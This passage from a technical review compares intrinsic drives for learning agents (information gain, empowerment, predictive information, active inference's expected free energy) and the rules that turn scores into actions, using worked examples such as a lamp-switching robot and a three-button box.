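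A prior also determines what the agent thinks there is to learn. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter gave an agent driven by information gain two different models of a maze that contained one reward dispenser. The first model included the maze's layout, so only the dispenser's location was unknown. When the agent found the dispenser, a single hypothesis remained, so it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The second model had separate beliefs about every tile, and with it the agent found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. The drive was the same, so a report that information gain explores well is incomplete without a description of the model.

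The second model also needed much less computation. A list of every possible 6-by-6 maze would have about 70 billion entries even with just two kinds of tile, whereas the time to update separate beliefs does not grow with the size of the maze.

### The cost of exact updating

Counting outcomes works only if the agent can observe them. Suppose the robot knows that the lamp is initially off and that its sensor misreads one time in ten, but not the probability $\theta$ that the "on" command works. Its prior over $\theta$ is uniform. It sends "on" and reads "bright".

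Two histories could explain this. Either the lamp came on, in which case the beliefs about $\theta$ should be Beta(2, 1), or it stayed off and the sensor erred, in which case they should be Beta(1, 2). The first history has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The exact posterior is a mixture of the two, and the forecast for the command is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.63$$

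The next step splits each of these histories again, so with $|\mathcal{E}|$ hidden states the exact update has to sum over $|\mathcal{E}|^t$ histories. Conjugate priors make each term easy to calculate but do not reduce the number of terms. A program can merge histories that end in the same state with the same counts, which helps greatly when there is one unknown probability but much less in the full corridor, which has 1,559 unknown probabilities.

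A perfect memory is feasible because the record grows only in proportion to time. But Biehl and colleagues' agent stores the raw record and none of its conclusions, so it has to relearn everything at every step.

Looking ahead also requires a lot of computation. In the corridor, each extra step multiplies the number of combinations of reading, state and command by $2 \times 20 \times 4 = 160$, so five steps produce about 105 billion combinations for each starting state and each value of $\theta$. Biehl and colleagues conclude that direct Bayesian updating is feasible only for the simplest systems, and even then only for very short times.

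### Variational approximation and overconfidence

Active inference avoids the sum over histories by means of variational inference, which turns updating into an optimisation problem. The agent chooses a family of simple distributions $r$ and searches it for the member closest to the exact posterior factor. The usual choice is the mean-field family, which treats every past state and every parameter as independent of the rest:

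$$r(e_{0:t-1}, \theta) = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} r(e_\tau)\,\prod_{i=1}^{3} r(\theta^i)$$

The agent cannot measure the distance to the exact posterior directly, because it doesn't have the exact posterior. It minimises a quantity called the variational free energy instead:

$$\mathcal{F} = -\log q(s_{0:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1}) + D\bigl(r(E_{0:t-1}, \Theta)\,\|\,q(E_{0:t-1}, \Theta \mid m_t)\bigr)$$

The agent can compute $\mathcal{F}$ from $r$ and the generative model alone. The first term is the surprise of the data so far, which is the same for every $r$, so reducing $\mathcal{F}$ brings $r$ closer to the exact posterior. Biehl and colleagues approximate only the posterior factor and keep the predictive factor exact. All the drives in the table then work with $r$ in place of $q$, although looking far ahead still takes as much computation as before.

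The approximation tends to be overconfident. In the lamp example, the exact posterior leaves a 10% chance that the lamp is still off, while the best mean-field approximation leaves about 4%. In the exact posterior, an unlit lamp and an unreliable switch are correlated because together they explain the reading. The mean-field family cannot represent that correlation. Because the lamp is probably on, the approximation's estimate of the switch's reliability rises, which in turn raises the probability that the lamp is on, in effect counting one reading twice. Biehl and colleagues warn that variational methods tend to ignore possibilities with low probability, which can lead to poor decisions. This could be especially harmful for a curious agent, since those possibilities may be the ones it ought to test.

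Variational updating also slows down as time passes. In a widely used algorithm, the computation in each round of optimisation grows with the square of the elapsed time, and experiments suggest that the number of rounds grows too. Biehl and colleagues suggest that the agent could forget old data, which would also help it when a switch breaks. Some variational families are more accurate than the mean field but need more computation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes a compromise, the marginal approximation, which is nearly as simple as the mean field but gives results closer to those of the more accurate Bethe approximation.

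### Different drives on the same beliefs

A framework like this should let researchers give several agents identical beliefs and vary only the drive. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, using a 25-cell grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source filled and emptied at random, and the agent could check a source only by standing on it. Between visits, the agent's belief that food was there drifted back towards the long-run average. An agent died if it ran out of energy.

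They tested empowerment, expected free energy and the maximum occupancy principle, which favours varied future paths. The empowerment and active inference agents mostly stayed near one of the two food sources. The occupancy agent travelled between them, making 13.3 crossings per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with a similar lifespan and similarly random choices.

The result for empowerment is hard to interpret. Calculating empowerment requires considering every sequence of actions, so Mylonas and Moreno-Bote limited it to five steps. The two food sources are eight steps apart, so the agent could not take the other corner into account from where it stood. All three agents also knew the dynamics, including how often food appeared, and had to infer only whether food was currently there. The comparison therefore shows how the drives respond to a hidden state,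 but not how they would respond to unknown parameters.

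## How scores are turned into actions

An agent with beliefs and a drive has a score for every sequence of actions it might take, but it still needs a rule for choosing one. Biehl and colleagues treat this rule as a separate part of the agent, which a designer can replace without changing the beliefs or the drive. Replacing it can change the agent's behaviour a good deal. For example, a robot may stay beside a lamp it already knows under one rule and try an unfamiliar switch under another.

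### Taking the best sequence

The simplest rule is to take the highest score, which mathematicians write as argmax:

1. Score every sequence of actions up to the horizon.
2. Issue the first action of the best sequence.
3. Record the new reading, update the beliefs, discard the rest of the sequence and return to step 1.

The corridor robot scores its 64 three-step sequences, then takes one action from the sequence with the best score. The rule is deterministic, so the same memory always leads to the same action unless two sequences tie for best.

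Replanning lets the agent react to events even though each sequence it scores is open-loop. If the slipping robot tries "forward" first, replanning raises its chance of ending up exactly one cell ahead after two steps from 0.8 to 0.96, because it can try again after a slip. If it starts with "stay", it has no second attempt and its chance remains 0.8. The plans "forward, stay" and "stay, forward" still both score 0.8, because the scores leave out replanning.

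### Softmax and precision

The softmax rule gives every sequence some probability, and gives more to those with higher scores:

$$p(a_{t:h} \mid m_t) = \frac{e^{\lambda \hat{Q}(a_{t:h},\,m_t)}}{\sum_{a'_{t:h}} e^{\lambda \hat{Q}(a'_{t:h},\,m_t)}}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the precision (usually written $\gamma$ in papers on active inference). At $\lambda = 0$ all sequences are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches argmax.

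The robot with Beta(5, 2) beliefs about its wheels expected 0.18 bits of information from "forward, forward" and none from "stay, stay". If these are its only options, it picks "forward, forward" with probability 0.54 at a precision of 1 and 0.97 at a precision of 20.

Under softmax, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it, so an action with several good continuations can be more probable than one with a single excellent continuation. Suppose action A begins two sequences that score 1 and 0, and action B begins two that both score 0.9. Argmax selects A. Softmax selects B 57% of the time at a precision of 1, but only 21% of the time at a precision of 20.

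Reinforcement learning researchers often use softmax to add exploration. Biehl and colleagues think this should be unnecessary for many intrinsic drives, which already cause exploration. They also mention that low precision can be interpreted as reflecting the effort of choosing carefully. Some randomness is still useful in case the agent's model is wrong. A robot that wrongly models its lamp switch as dead may never press it under argmax, but will eventually press it under softmax.

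A fixed precision does not suit every drive, because the scores differ in scale. At a precision of 20, an agent driven by information gain chooses to toss a new coin over doing nothing with probability 0.996. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the expected gain from another toss is 0.007 bits, and the probability of tossing again has dropped to 0.53. The agent therefore behaves more randomly as it learns. Differences in empowerment do not fade in the same way, so an agent driven by empowerment could stay decisive at the same precision.

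### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling puts the randomness into the beliefs instead:

1. Draw one set of parameters $\theta$ and one present state from the agent's beliefs.
2. Score every sequence as if these were the truth.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence.

Suppose a robot driven by empowerment must choose between two lamps. The old lamp gives it 0.53 bits of control. The new lamp has a switch that either works perfectly, which would give 1 bit, or is dead, and the robot considers these equally likely. If the robot averages its forecasts over both possibilities, the new lamp scores only 0.19 bits, so under argmax it stays at the old one. Under Thompson sampling, it samples a working switch half the time, and then it goes to the new lamp and learns whether the switch works.

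Biehl and colleagues point out that the rule can't be used with any drive that scores beliefs about the parameters. An agent that draws a $\theta$ and treats it as certain has nothing left to learn about $\theta$, so the information gain of every action is zero. Empowerment and predictive information still work because they require only forecasts of states and readings.

A Thompson sampler may learn a lot, but it doesn't take future learning into account when it plans. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes sampling from the posterior and then planning myopically as a common way to avoid the harder problem of working out how each possible observation would change the agent's beliefs and next action.

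### Planning to learn

Bayes-adaptive planning solves the harder problem by making the agent's beliefs part of the state. The best way to learn is then the best policy in this larger decision problem, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains for agents with external rewards. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, solve the version in which the only aim is information. With $\tau$ steps left, the value of action $a$ is

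$$\hat{Q}_\tau(m,a) = g(a,m) + \sum_s q(s \mid a,m)\,\max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{\tau-1}(m',a')$$

where $g$ is the expected information gain of the next observation and $m'$ is the memory after adding $a$ and $s$. With no steps left the value is zero. Because the maximum stands inside the sum, the agent may choose a different next action for each reading. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed lifespan that follows these values gathers the most information it can expect to.

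Suppose an agent is beside a coin it has tossed ten times, with five heads, and a coin it has never tossed is one step away. Tossing the old coin again would give 0.058 bits of expected information and taking the step would give none, so an agent that looks only one action ahead stays where it is. An agent that looks two actions ahead walks to the new coin, because walking there and tossing it once would give 0.28 bits, while tossing the old coin twice would give about 0.11.

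The calculation branches at every action and every reading. With four commands and two readings, ten steps produce $8^{10}$ branches, or about a billion. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an approximation for environments in which the agent sees the state and counts transitions:

1. From the present counts, compute the expected information gain and the estimated transition probabilities for every state and action.
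2. Treat both tables as fixed, and find the policy that collects the most gain, with later gains discounted.
3. Take one step, add the observed transition to the counts and return to step 1.

Step 2 takes polynomial time, but it doesn't account for how learning will change the tables during the plan. For example, it counts another 0.28 bits for a second toss of a new coin, when the true expected gain is about 0.20. The error shrinks with the square of the smallest count. If random actions can eventually take the agent from any state to any other, the ratio between the exact and approximate values tends to 1.

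Sun and colleagues also explain how information gain differs from an ordinary reward. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads and then tails, the first toss changes the agent's beliefs by 0.28 bits and the second by 0.38, a total of 0.66. Yet the final beliefs differ from the original ones by only 0.18 bits, because the second toss partly undid the first. The two measures are equal only on average over all the outcomes the agent thinks possible, at 0.48 bits for two tosses. An agent can therefore add up expected gains when it plans ahead, but the sum of the gains it has received does not measure what it now knows.

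### Training a policy on the drive

Most large learning agents train a policy, usually a neural network, with the drive as its reward, instead of enumerating action sequences. As *Exploration Potential* (2016) notes, researchers usually add the drive as a bonus to an external reward. After training, choosing an action takes one pass through the network, and the policy can respond to each reading.

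The policy is hard to train because the reward changes while it is learning. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes agents that compare the distribution over a network's weights before and after an update, and use the difference as the reward. The same experience therefore earns a smaller reward once the model has learned from it. A policy trained on the first few tosses of a coin may keep returning to it when there is almost nothing left to learn. The designer can recompute old rewards with the current model, or make the policy learn fast enough to track the changing reward. Empowerment also changes as the model improves, but it should settle at a value above zero wherever the agent has control.

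### Expected free energy

Active inference scores a sequence of actions by its expected free energy, $G$, and prefers sequences where $G$ is low. For one future step $\tau$, and for given actions and memory, a common form is

$$G_\tau = \underbrace{D\bigl(q(S_\tau)\,\|\,C(S_\tau)\bigr)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{H_q(S_\tau \mid E_\tau)}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{I_q(S_\tau;\Theta)}_{\text{novelty}}$$

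Risk measures how far the predicted readings differ from a preferred distribution $C$. The designer sets a goal through $C$, for example by giving a high probability to sensing food. Biehl and colleagues mostly leave risk out of their analysis because they consider it extrinsic.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the reading that would remain if the agent knew the state. It is high where the sensor is unreliable.

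Novelty is the expected information gain about the parameters, the same quantity that a knowledge-seeking agent maximizes. The 2015 version has no novelty term because its matrices are fixed. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) has two novelty terms, one for the sensor dynamics and one for the environment dynamics. It also defines risk over states instead of readings.

Risk and ambiguity together contain a further reward for information, which appears when the entropies are rearranged:

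$$D\bigl(q(S_\tau)\,\|\,C(S_\tau)\bigr) + H_q(S_\tau \mid E_\tau) = -\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log C(S_\tau)\bigr] - I_q(S_\tau;E_\tau)$$

The last term is the information the reading gives about the hidden state. Unlike information gain about $\theta$, this term gives a lost robot a reason to look at a landmark even in a corridor the robot knows perfectly.

Suppose a lost robot is equally likely to be in either half of its corridor and has no preference between bright and dark readings. It can face a wall that always reads dark, a lamp that flickers at random, or a landmark that correctly shows which half the robot is in nine times out of ten. The robot already knows the dynamics, so novelty is zero for all three options.

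| What the robot faces | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flickering lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Landmark | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The robot chooses the landmark over the predictable wall and the noisy lamp. This choice depends on $C$. If the designer had given the robot a strong preference for dark readings, it would have faced the wall.

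### One optimisation for beliefs and actions

Active inference is also a theory of how an agent selects actions. In the 2015 version by Friston and colleagues, a single optimisation updates the agent's beliefs and produces a distribution over actions. Biehl and colleagues reconstruct this version in stages.

Biehl and colleagues start from the generative model, in which future actions do not depend on the past. Inference in such a model could not guide the agent's choice of actions, so they add the softmax rule to the model as a prior over action sequences. The agent then approximates both its beliefs and this distribution over actions. Written out, this problem splits into two independent parts. The part for actions uses exact beliefs, so the approximate beliefs from the other part play no role in choosing actions.

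Active inference removes the split by computing the softmax from the approximate beliefs $r$:

$$\min_{r,\,\rho}\;\mathcal{F}[r] + D\bigl(\rho(A)\,\|\,q_r(A)\bigr), \qquad q_r(a) \propto e^{\lambda \hat{Q}(a,\,r)}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the variational free energy, which measures how well the beliefs fit the data, and $\rho$ is the distribution the agent draws its actions from. The beliefs now appear in both terms.

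The coupling has an effect only when $\rho$ cannot match $q_r$ exactly. If $\rho$ can take any shape, it can match $q_r$ whatever the beliefs are. The second term is then zero, and the agent behaves the same as one that updates its beliefs first and then applies softmax. An exact match is impossible in the full 2015 version, because the agent also infers the precision $\lambda$ and treats it as independent of the actions. The agent can then settle on beliefs that fit the data slightly worse if they lower the second term enough, so its preferences may influence its beliefs.

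This optimisation does not require $\hat{Q}$ to be expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues conclude that empowerment, predictive information or information gain could replace it, since these measures require much the same beliefs. This is a formal result, and their paper contains no simulations of such agents.

Biehl and colleagues also find that the scheme is not a standard variational inference problem. Standard variational inference moves an approximation towards a fixed model, but here the beliefs being adjusted are also part of the model. They could neither find nor construct a model for which ordinary variational inference gives the 2015 procedure. As a result, the usual algorithm, which optimises one group of variables at a time, may fail, although gradient descent may still work.

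### Does exploration follow from free energy?

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that expected free energy does not follow from the argument usually given for it. That argument is that living systems minimise variational free energy, so when they plan they must minimise the free energy they expect in the future. If expected free energy did follow from this basic principle of the theory, replacing it would be hard to justify.

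They take the variational free energy, apply it to a future step and average over the readings the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF. With $\tilde{p}$ for the model that contains the agent's preferences, and leaving out novelty, the two quantities are

$$\text{FEF} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(e \mid s) - \log \tilde{p}(s,e)\bigr] \qquad\qquad G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(e) - \log \tilde{p}(s,e)\bigr]$$

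The FEF contains the beliefs about the state after the reading, while $G$ contains the beliefs before it. The difference between them is exactly the expected information gain about the state:

$$G = \text{FEF} - I_q(S;E)$$

An agent that minimised the FEF would seek its preferred readings while learning as little as possible. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term in expected free energy is there by construction and does not come from variational inference. They do not object to using it. They think the result helps active inference by allowing other objectives, and cite Biehl and colleagues in support. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also treats variational and expected free energy as distinct quantities, the first for fitting beliefs to data and the second for evaluating predicted futures.

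Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the relative entropy between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers:

$$\text{FEEF} = D\bigl(q(S,E)\,\|\,\tilde{p}(S,E)\bigr)$$

The FEEF has a clear meaning, and they show that it contains the same information-gain term as $G$. They infer that an agent minimising the FEEF will explore in the same way as one minimising $G$, which seems too strong. Their preference model takes the beliefs about the state given the reading directly from the agent's own model, so $\tilde{p}(s,e) = C(s)\,q(e \mid s)$. If those beliefs are exact, the FEEF reduces to the risk, $D(q(S)\,\|\,C(S))$. The information gain is still in the formula, but another term cancels it. In the table above, the landmark and the flickering lamp both have zero risk, so an agent that minimised the FEEF would be indifferent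 between them.

### Active inference agents that learn their transitions

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* tests whether the scheme works when the agent has to learn the environment dynamics. The study compares agents that remember their past actions with agents that have to infer them from what they observed. Biehl and colleagues' agent, which has perfect memory, is of the first kind. Both kinds of agent in the study saw their location and knew the sensor dynamics, but started with random transition matrices, which they updated after each episode. The transitions were deterministic, and each agent had a preferred location.

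In a T-shaped maze, ten agents with a record of their actions and ten without one had 100 episodes of four steps and chose among 64 action sequences. The agents with a record all failed in the first six episodes. From episode 33 they all reached the goal, apart from a few lapses. The agents without a record reached the same level at episode 36 and made somewhat more mistakes.

The other test was a 3×3 grid in which six of the 256 sequences led from one corner to the goal in the opposite corner. All agents of both kinds succeeded by about episode 38, but the success rate then fell, to below 50% in some episodes. It stayed mostly above 60% from about episode 60 until the end at episode 180. Some sequences that missed the goal became more probable than ones that reached it, even late in training.

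Expected free energy rose during the first 30 to 40 episodes of the maze test, although the agents were supposed to minimise it. The agents' early models were wrong, which made the scores computed from them wrong too. Risk also far outweighed novelty in the total expected free energy, so the experiment provides little evidence of how active inference agents would behave without a goal. It does show that they can learn transitions well enough to reach a goal, at least in tiny deterministic worlds.

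### Free Energy Projective Simulation

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, separate learning about the world from pursuing a goal. Their agent receives no external reward and stores its model as a graph instead of a neural network. Each observation has several nodes, called clones, which can come to stand for different hidden states that look the same. When the agent predicts several observations correctly in a row, it strengthens the links it used, and links that began longer runs gain more.

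The agent chooses actions by softmax over expected free energy, with a scaling parameter $\zeta$ in place of $\lambda$. It favours actions with low expected free energy when $\zeta$ is negative, as in ordinary active inference, and high when $\zeta$ is positive. To plan for a distant goal, the agent passes the preference for the target observation backwards through its graph, from each state to the states that lead to it, so that it needs to evaluate expected free energy only one step ahead.

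During an optional "wandering" phase the agent has no goal. Pazem and colleagues set its preferences equal to the model's own forecast averaged over actions, which turns the expected free energy of an action into

$$D\bigl(q(b' \mid b,a)\,\|\,q(b' \mid b)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is the present node and $b'$ the next. Minimising this would keep the agent where its actions make little difference, so they make $\zeta$ positive and the agent seeks high values instead. They call the quantity information gain, but it concerns the next state and not the parameters. It has the same form as $d_i$ in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and its average over the agent's actions is the mutual information between action and next state. That makes it closer to empowerment than to curiosity. It does not fade with learning, and in the experiments it levelled off quickly whether or not the model was accurate.

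In the smaller test, an agent had to wait one step after a light came on and then press a lever for food. The light looked the same at both steps, so the agent had to use a different clone for each step. Pazem and colleagues trained 100 agents for 4,000 episodes, either with food as the goal from the start or with random actions first. Most agents ended up with equivalent models, but some that had food as the goal from the start had not converged by the end.

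The larger test was a 3×3 grid where the agent sensed only one of four smell intensities, so different cells could smell alike. Thirty agents per setting trained for 40,000 episodes of 80 steps. The measure was the number of observations an agent predicted correctly in a row. With $\zeta = 0$, which makes every action equally likely, the average was 60. The best settings gave averages of up to 69, with $\zeta = -3$ for agents with a goal and $\zeta = +1$ for wandering agents. At $\zeta = +3$, wandering agents reached only 50, fewer than with random actions, even though their drive was the same as at $\zeta = +1$. Pazem and colleagues suggest that such greedy agents did not return often enough to places they had already explored.

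Agents with a goal learned faster, reaching an average of 65 correct predictions after 17,500 episodes, while wandering agents took 28,000. But these figures partly reflect where each agent chose to go. When Pazem and colleagues made the trained agents act at random, the middle half of the wandering agents predicted 36 to 40 steps correctly, compared with 25 to 39 for the middle half of the goal-directed agents. The gap widened when agents could track several candidate states at once. All the wandering agents whose models had converged then predicted 76 steps correctly, while the middle half of the goal-directed agents predicted 47 to 73.

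Agents with a converged model could also switch to a target in the opposite corner without any new experience. They changed only the preference distribution, recomputed the policy from the same graph, and took nearly optimal routes to the new target.

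## How uncertainty about the dynamics changes what each drive recommends

The drives differ most clearly in a problem small enough to work out by hand. A box has a lamp and three buttons. In world 1, button A turns the lamp on and button B turns it off. In world 2, these effects are reversed. In both worlds, button C turns the lamp on or off with equal probability. An agent presses one button per step and always sees whether the lamp is on. It knows all of this except which world it is in, and it gives each world a probability of one half.

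The table gives each button's score in bits, at the start and after the agent has learned which world it is in by pressing A.

| Drive | A or B, at the start | C, at the start | A or B, world known | C, world known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected surprise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictive information of pressing the button twice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment at the next press, ignoring the coming reading | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
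| Empowerment at the next press, using the coming reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Information gain, surprise and predictive information

At the start, the agent expects A to light the lamp with probability 1/2, so its total uncertainty about the reading is 1 bit. If it knew the dynamics, it would have no uncertainty, so the noise is 0 and the expected information gain is 1 bit. The total for C is also 1 bit, but all of it is noise, so the expected gain is 0.

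C scores zero only because the agent already knows that C is a fair coin. With a uniform prior over C's bias, the first press of C would be worth 0.28 bits, and the agent would have a reason to try it a few times.

Learning progress makes the same recommendation as information gain here. After one press of A, the updated model gives that reading a probability of 1 where the old model gave it 1/2, so the reading's surprisal falls by 1 bit. Pressing C never improves the model's predictions of C's readings. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) hypothesises that an agent which keeps making learning progress needs no separate reward for novelty, because progress requires information the model does not yet have. But novelty does not guarantee learning progress, since C's readings remain surprising at every press even though the model learns nothing from them.

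An agent that maximises expected surprise has no preference at the start. If it breaks ties at random, it takes 1.5 presses on average to press A or B and find out which world it is in. From then on only C can surprise it, so it presses C forever. Laurent Orseau, who introduced an agent of this kind in 2011, acknowledged its attraction to noise in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Rewarding rarely seen readings would not fix this, because if C displayed a new random picture at each press, every press would be novel too.

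Pressing A twice gives two matching readings, which at the start are equally likely to be both bright or both dark. The first reading has an entropy of 1 bit and determines the second, so the predictive information is 1 bit. Once the agent knows how the box works, it can forecast both readings with certainty, and the predictive information falls to zero because the whole bit came from the agent's ignorance. In this box, predictive information therefore makes the agent try A or B and then loses its effect, much like curiosity. If the box had a fourth button that left the lamp unchanged, pressing C and then that button would always score 1 bit, because the second reading would repeat a random first one.

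Expected free energy depends on how the designer sets the preferences. Without the risk term, it gives the same scores as information gain, because the agent sees the lamp perfectly and ambiguity is zero. The designer might add the risk term and prefer light and dark with equal probability, which looks neutral. But once the agent knows the dynamics, it presses C forever, because C matches the even split exactly, while A and B each give a predictable reading that is 1 bit away from it. The ambiguity term doesn't prevent this, because it penalises noise in the sensor and C's coin is part of the environment dynamics.

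### Ignorance looks like lack of control

In either world the agent can choose whether the lamp is lit, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Under its averaged beliefs, every button lights the lamp with probability 1/2, so the reading carries no information about which button was pressed and the calculated empowerment is 0. *Active Inference* (2026) uses "objective empowerment" for the value computed from the true transition probabilities and "subjective empowerment" for the value computed from the agent's beliefs.

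The error always has this direction when the comparison is with the worlds the agent thinks possible. Let $W_\theta(s \mid a)$ be the probability of each reading in world $\theta$, let $w_\theta$ be the agent's belief in that world, and write $C(W)$ for the capacity of a channel. Then

$$C\Bigl(\sum_\theta w_\theta W_\theta\Bigr) \le \sum_\theta w_\theta\, C(W_\theta)$$

In words, empowerment computed from averaged beliefs never exceeds the average empowerment over the possible worlds. The proof takes three steps.

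1. Fix any distribution over actions. The choice of action does not depend on the world, so $I(A;\Theta) = 0$.
2. Someone who learns the world as well as the reading knows at least as much about the action as someone who learns only the reading. Hence

$$I(A;S) \le I(A;S,\Theta) = I(A;\Theta) + I(A;S \mid \Theta) = \sum_\theta w_\theta\, I(A;S \mid \theta)$$

3. Each $I(A;S \mid \theta)$ is at most $C(W_\theta)$. The bound therefore holds for every distribution over actions, including the one that achieves the capacity of the averaged channel.

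Capacity is convex in the channel, so the capacity of an averaged channel is at most the average of the individual channels' capacities. Salge and colleagues give this inequality for an agent that does not know its state, and note that it follows from Jensen's inequality. The same argument holds when the agent does not know the dynamics.

There is also a limit on how much the agent can lose by averaging. For any fixed distribution over actions, expanding $I(S;A,\Theta)$ in two ways gives

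$$I(A;S \mid \Theta) - I(A;S) = I(S;\Theta \mid A) - I(S;\Theta)$$

The left side is the control that averaging hides. It cannot be larger than the first term on the right, which is the information gain the agent expects from the same actions. In the box, the agent's calculated empowerment and its expected information gain from pressing A add up to 1 bit at every level of belief. For example, if a worn label makes the agent 90% sure that it is in world 1, the empowerment is 0.53 bits and the information gain is 0.47 bits.

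An agent can calculate the correct capacity from a wrong model. If it were certain of the wrong world, it would still calculate the true capacity of 1 bit, but it would get darkness every time it pressed for light.

Averaging can make an empowerment-driven agent too cautious. Suppose the box stands near an old lamp that reliably gives 0.53 bits of control. The agent stays with the lamp, even though a single press of A would make the box worth 1 bit. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the general pattern, in which an agent avoids states that are noisy under its model, even where exploring them and updating the model would be better for its long-term empowerment. The paper adds that little theory existed beyond such qualitative points.

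Jung and colleagues correct for the problem by hand when they use empowerment to explore. Their agent predicts the next state for each action, calculates that state's empowerment, and then moves the score towards the highest value empowerment could take, in proportion to the model's uncertainty about the step:

$$\text{score} = (1-u)\,\mathcal{E}_n + u \log_2 N_n$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of action sequences and $u$ runs from 0 for the least uncertain prediction to 1 for the most uncertain. The bonus makes the agent optimistic about unfamiliar actions if $u$ falls as data accumulate, because it then disappears once the agent has practised. If $u$ instead measured how widely the results vary, an action like C would keep its bonus permanently.

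### Luck looks like control

An agent that relies on a single best estimate, instead of a distribution over worlds, can make the opposite mistake and overestimate its control. Suppose a different box has two buttons that each turn the lamp on or off with equal probability, so the true empowerment is 0. The agent presses each button once and takes the observed frequencies as the dynamics. Half the time the two results agree, and it calculates 0 bits. Otherwise, it concludes that one button always turns the lamp on and the other always turns it off, and it calculates 1 bit. Its estimate is therefore 0.5 bits on average.

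The average error shrinks with more data. It is about 0.29 bits after two presses of each button, and close to $0.36/n$ bits after $n$ presses of each when $n$ is large.

Having more actions makes an agent more likely to overestimate its empowerment from few samples. Suppose it has ten buttons, each of which gives one of two results with equal probability, so its choice of button has no effect. If it presses each button once, it will see both results in 511 cases out of 512 and calculate an empowerment of one bit. This happens because empowerment is defined as a maximum, so the estimate favours actions whose observed results differ, even if they differ only by chance. Since the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, an agent that plans several steps ahead will usually have tried each sequence rarely or never. Salge and colleagues warn that sparse samples can lead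 to large overestimates of mutual information.

A Bayesian agent with a separate uniform prior for each of the two buttons is misled much less. If the first two results differ, it predicts light with probability 2/3 for one button and 1/3 for the other, and calculates 0.08 bits. If they agree, it calculates 0 bits. The average is 0.04 bits, compared with 0.5 for the point estimate.

This agent still overestimates its control, which is consistent with the convexity result. That result compares the agent's value with the average empowerment across the worlds it considers possible, and the buttons differ in most of those worlds. Before any press, that average is about 0.15 bits, while the empowerment computed from the averaged forecasts is 0. The real box has an empowerment of 0, so it is less controllable than the average.

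### Using the coming reading

The empowerment score of Biehl and colleagues leaves out the reading that arrives between the next action and the one after it, and in the button box this matters a great deal. With $a$ for the next action, $A'$ for the one after it and $S'$ for the final reading, the score is

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{blind}}(a) = \max_{q(a')} I_q(A';S' \mid a, m)$$

Whichever button the agent presses first, it still predicts light with probability 1/2 for any button it might press second. All three buttons score 0, so the drive does not favor any of them.

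The alternative is to calculate the empowerment separately for each reading $s$ the agent might get after the first press, and then average:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{informed}}(a) = \sum_s q(s \mid a,m)\,\max_{q(a')} I_q(A';S' \mid a, s, m)$$

If the agent presses A or B, it learns from either reading which world it is in, and its empowerment at the next press is 1 bit. If it presses C, it learns nothing about the world from the reading, and its empowerment stays at 0. The scores for A, B and C are now 1, 1 and 0, so the agent experiments. The informed score is never lower than the blind one, because empowerment is convex in the forecast and the blind forecast is an average of the forecasts the agent would make after each reading.

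Averaging empowerment over the possible worlds would not have produced this preference. The average is 1 bit after each of A, B and C, because it measures the control the agent would have if it knew which world it was in, even if it never finds out. To make the agent explore, the score has to depend on what the agent will know after each action.

The hypothesis of Salge and colleagues therefore holds in the button box, where an empowerment-driven agent that models its own learning explores with no reward for curiosity. This works because a single press gives the agent enough information to change its forecasts for the next press. If that took several readings, the agent would have to plan further ahead to see any benefit.

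Exploring for the sake of control is also more selective than exploring for information. Suppose the box has another button, D, which turns the lamp off and always displays the same digit from 0 to 7. The agent does not know which digit it is, and the display stays blank when the agent presses the other buttons. Pressing D provides 3 bits of information, so a curious agent with time for one press chooses D over A. But pressing D does not help the agent control the lamp, because afterwards it still cannot tell A from B. It then has 1 bit of empowerment, from the choice between a digit and a blank display. After pressing A, it has three distinguishable outcomes and $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment.

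### Empowerment gain

An agent could be rewarded directly for finding out what it can control. Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, propose a drive based on improving the agent's own estimate of its empowerment. One simple way to turn the idea into a formula is to take the expected rise in calculated empowerment at a fixed state $x$:

$$EG(a) = \sum_s q(s \mid a,m)\,\bigl[\mathcal{E}(x, m') - \mathcal{E}(x, m)\bigr]$$

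where $m'$ is the memory after adding $a$ and $s$. Fixing the state matters because a robot that walks from a corner to the middle of a room gains empowerment without learning anything. In the box, the gain is 1 bit for A or B and 0 for C, and after the first press of A it is 0 for all three. Convexity guarantees that the expected gain is never negative.

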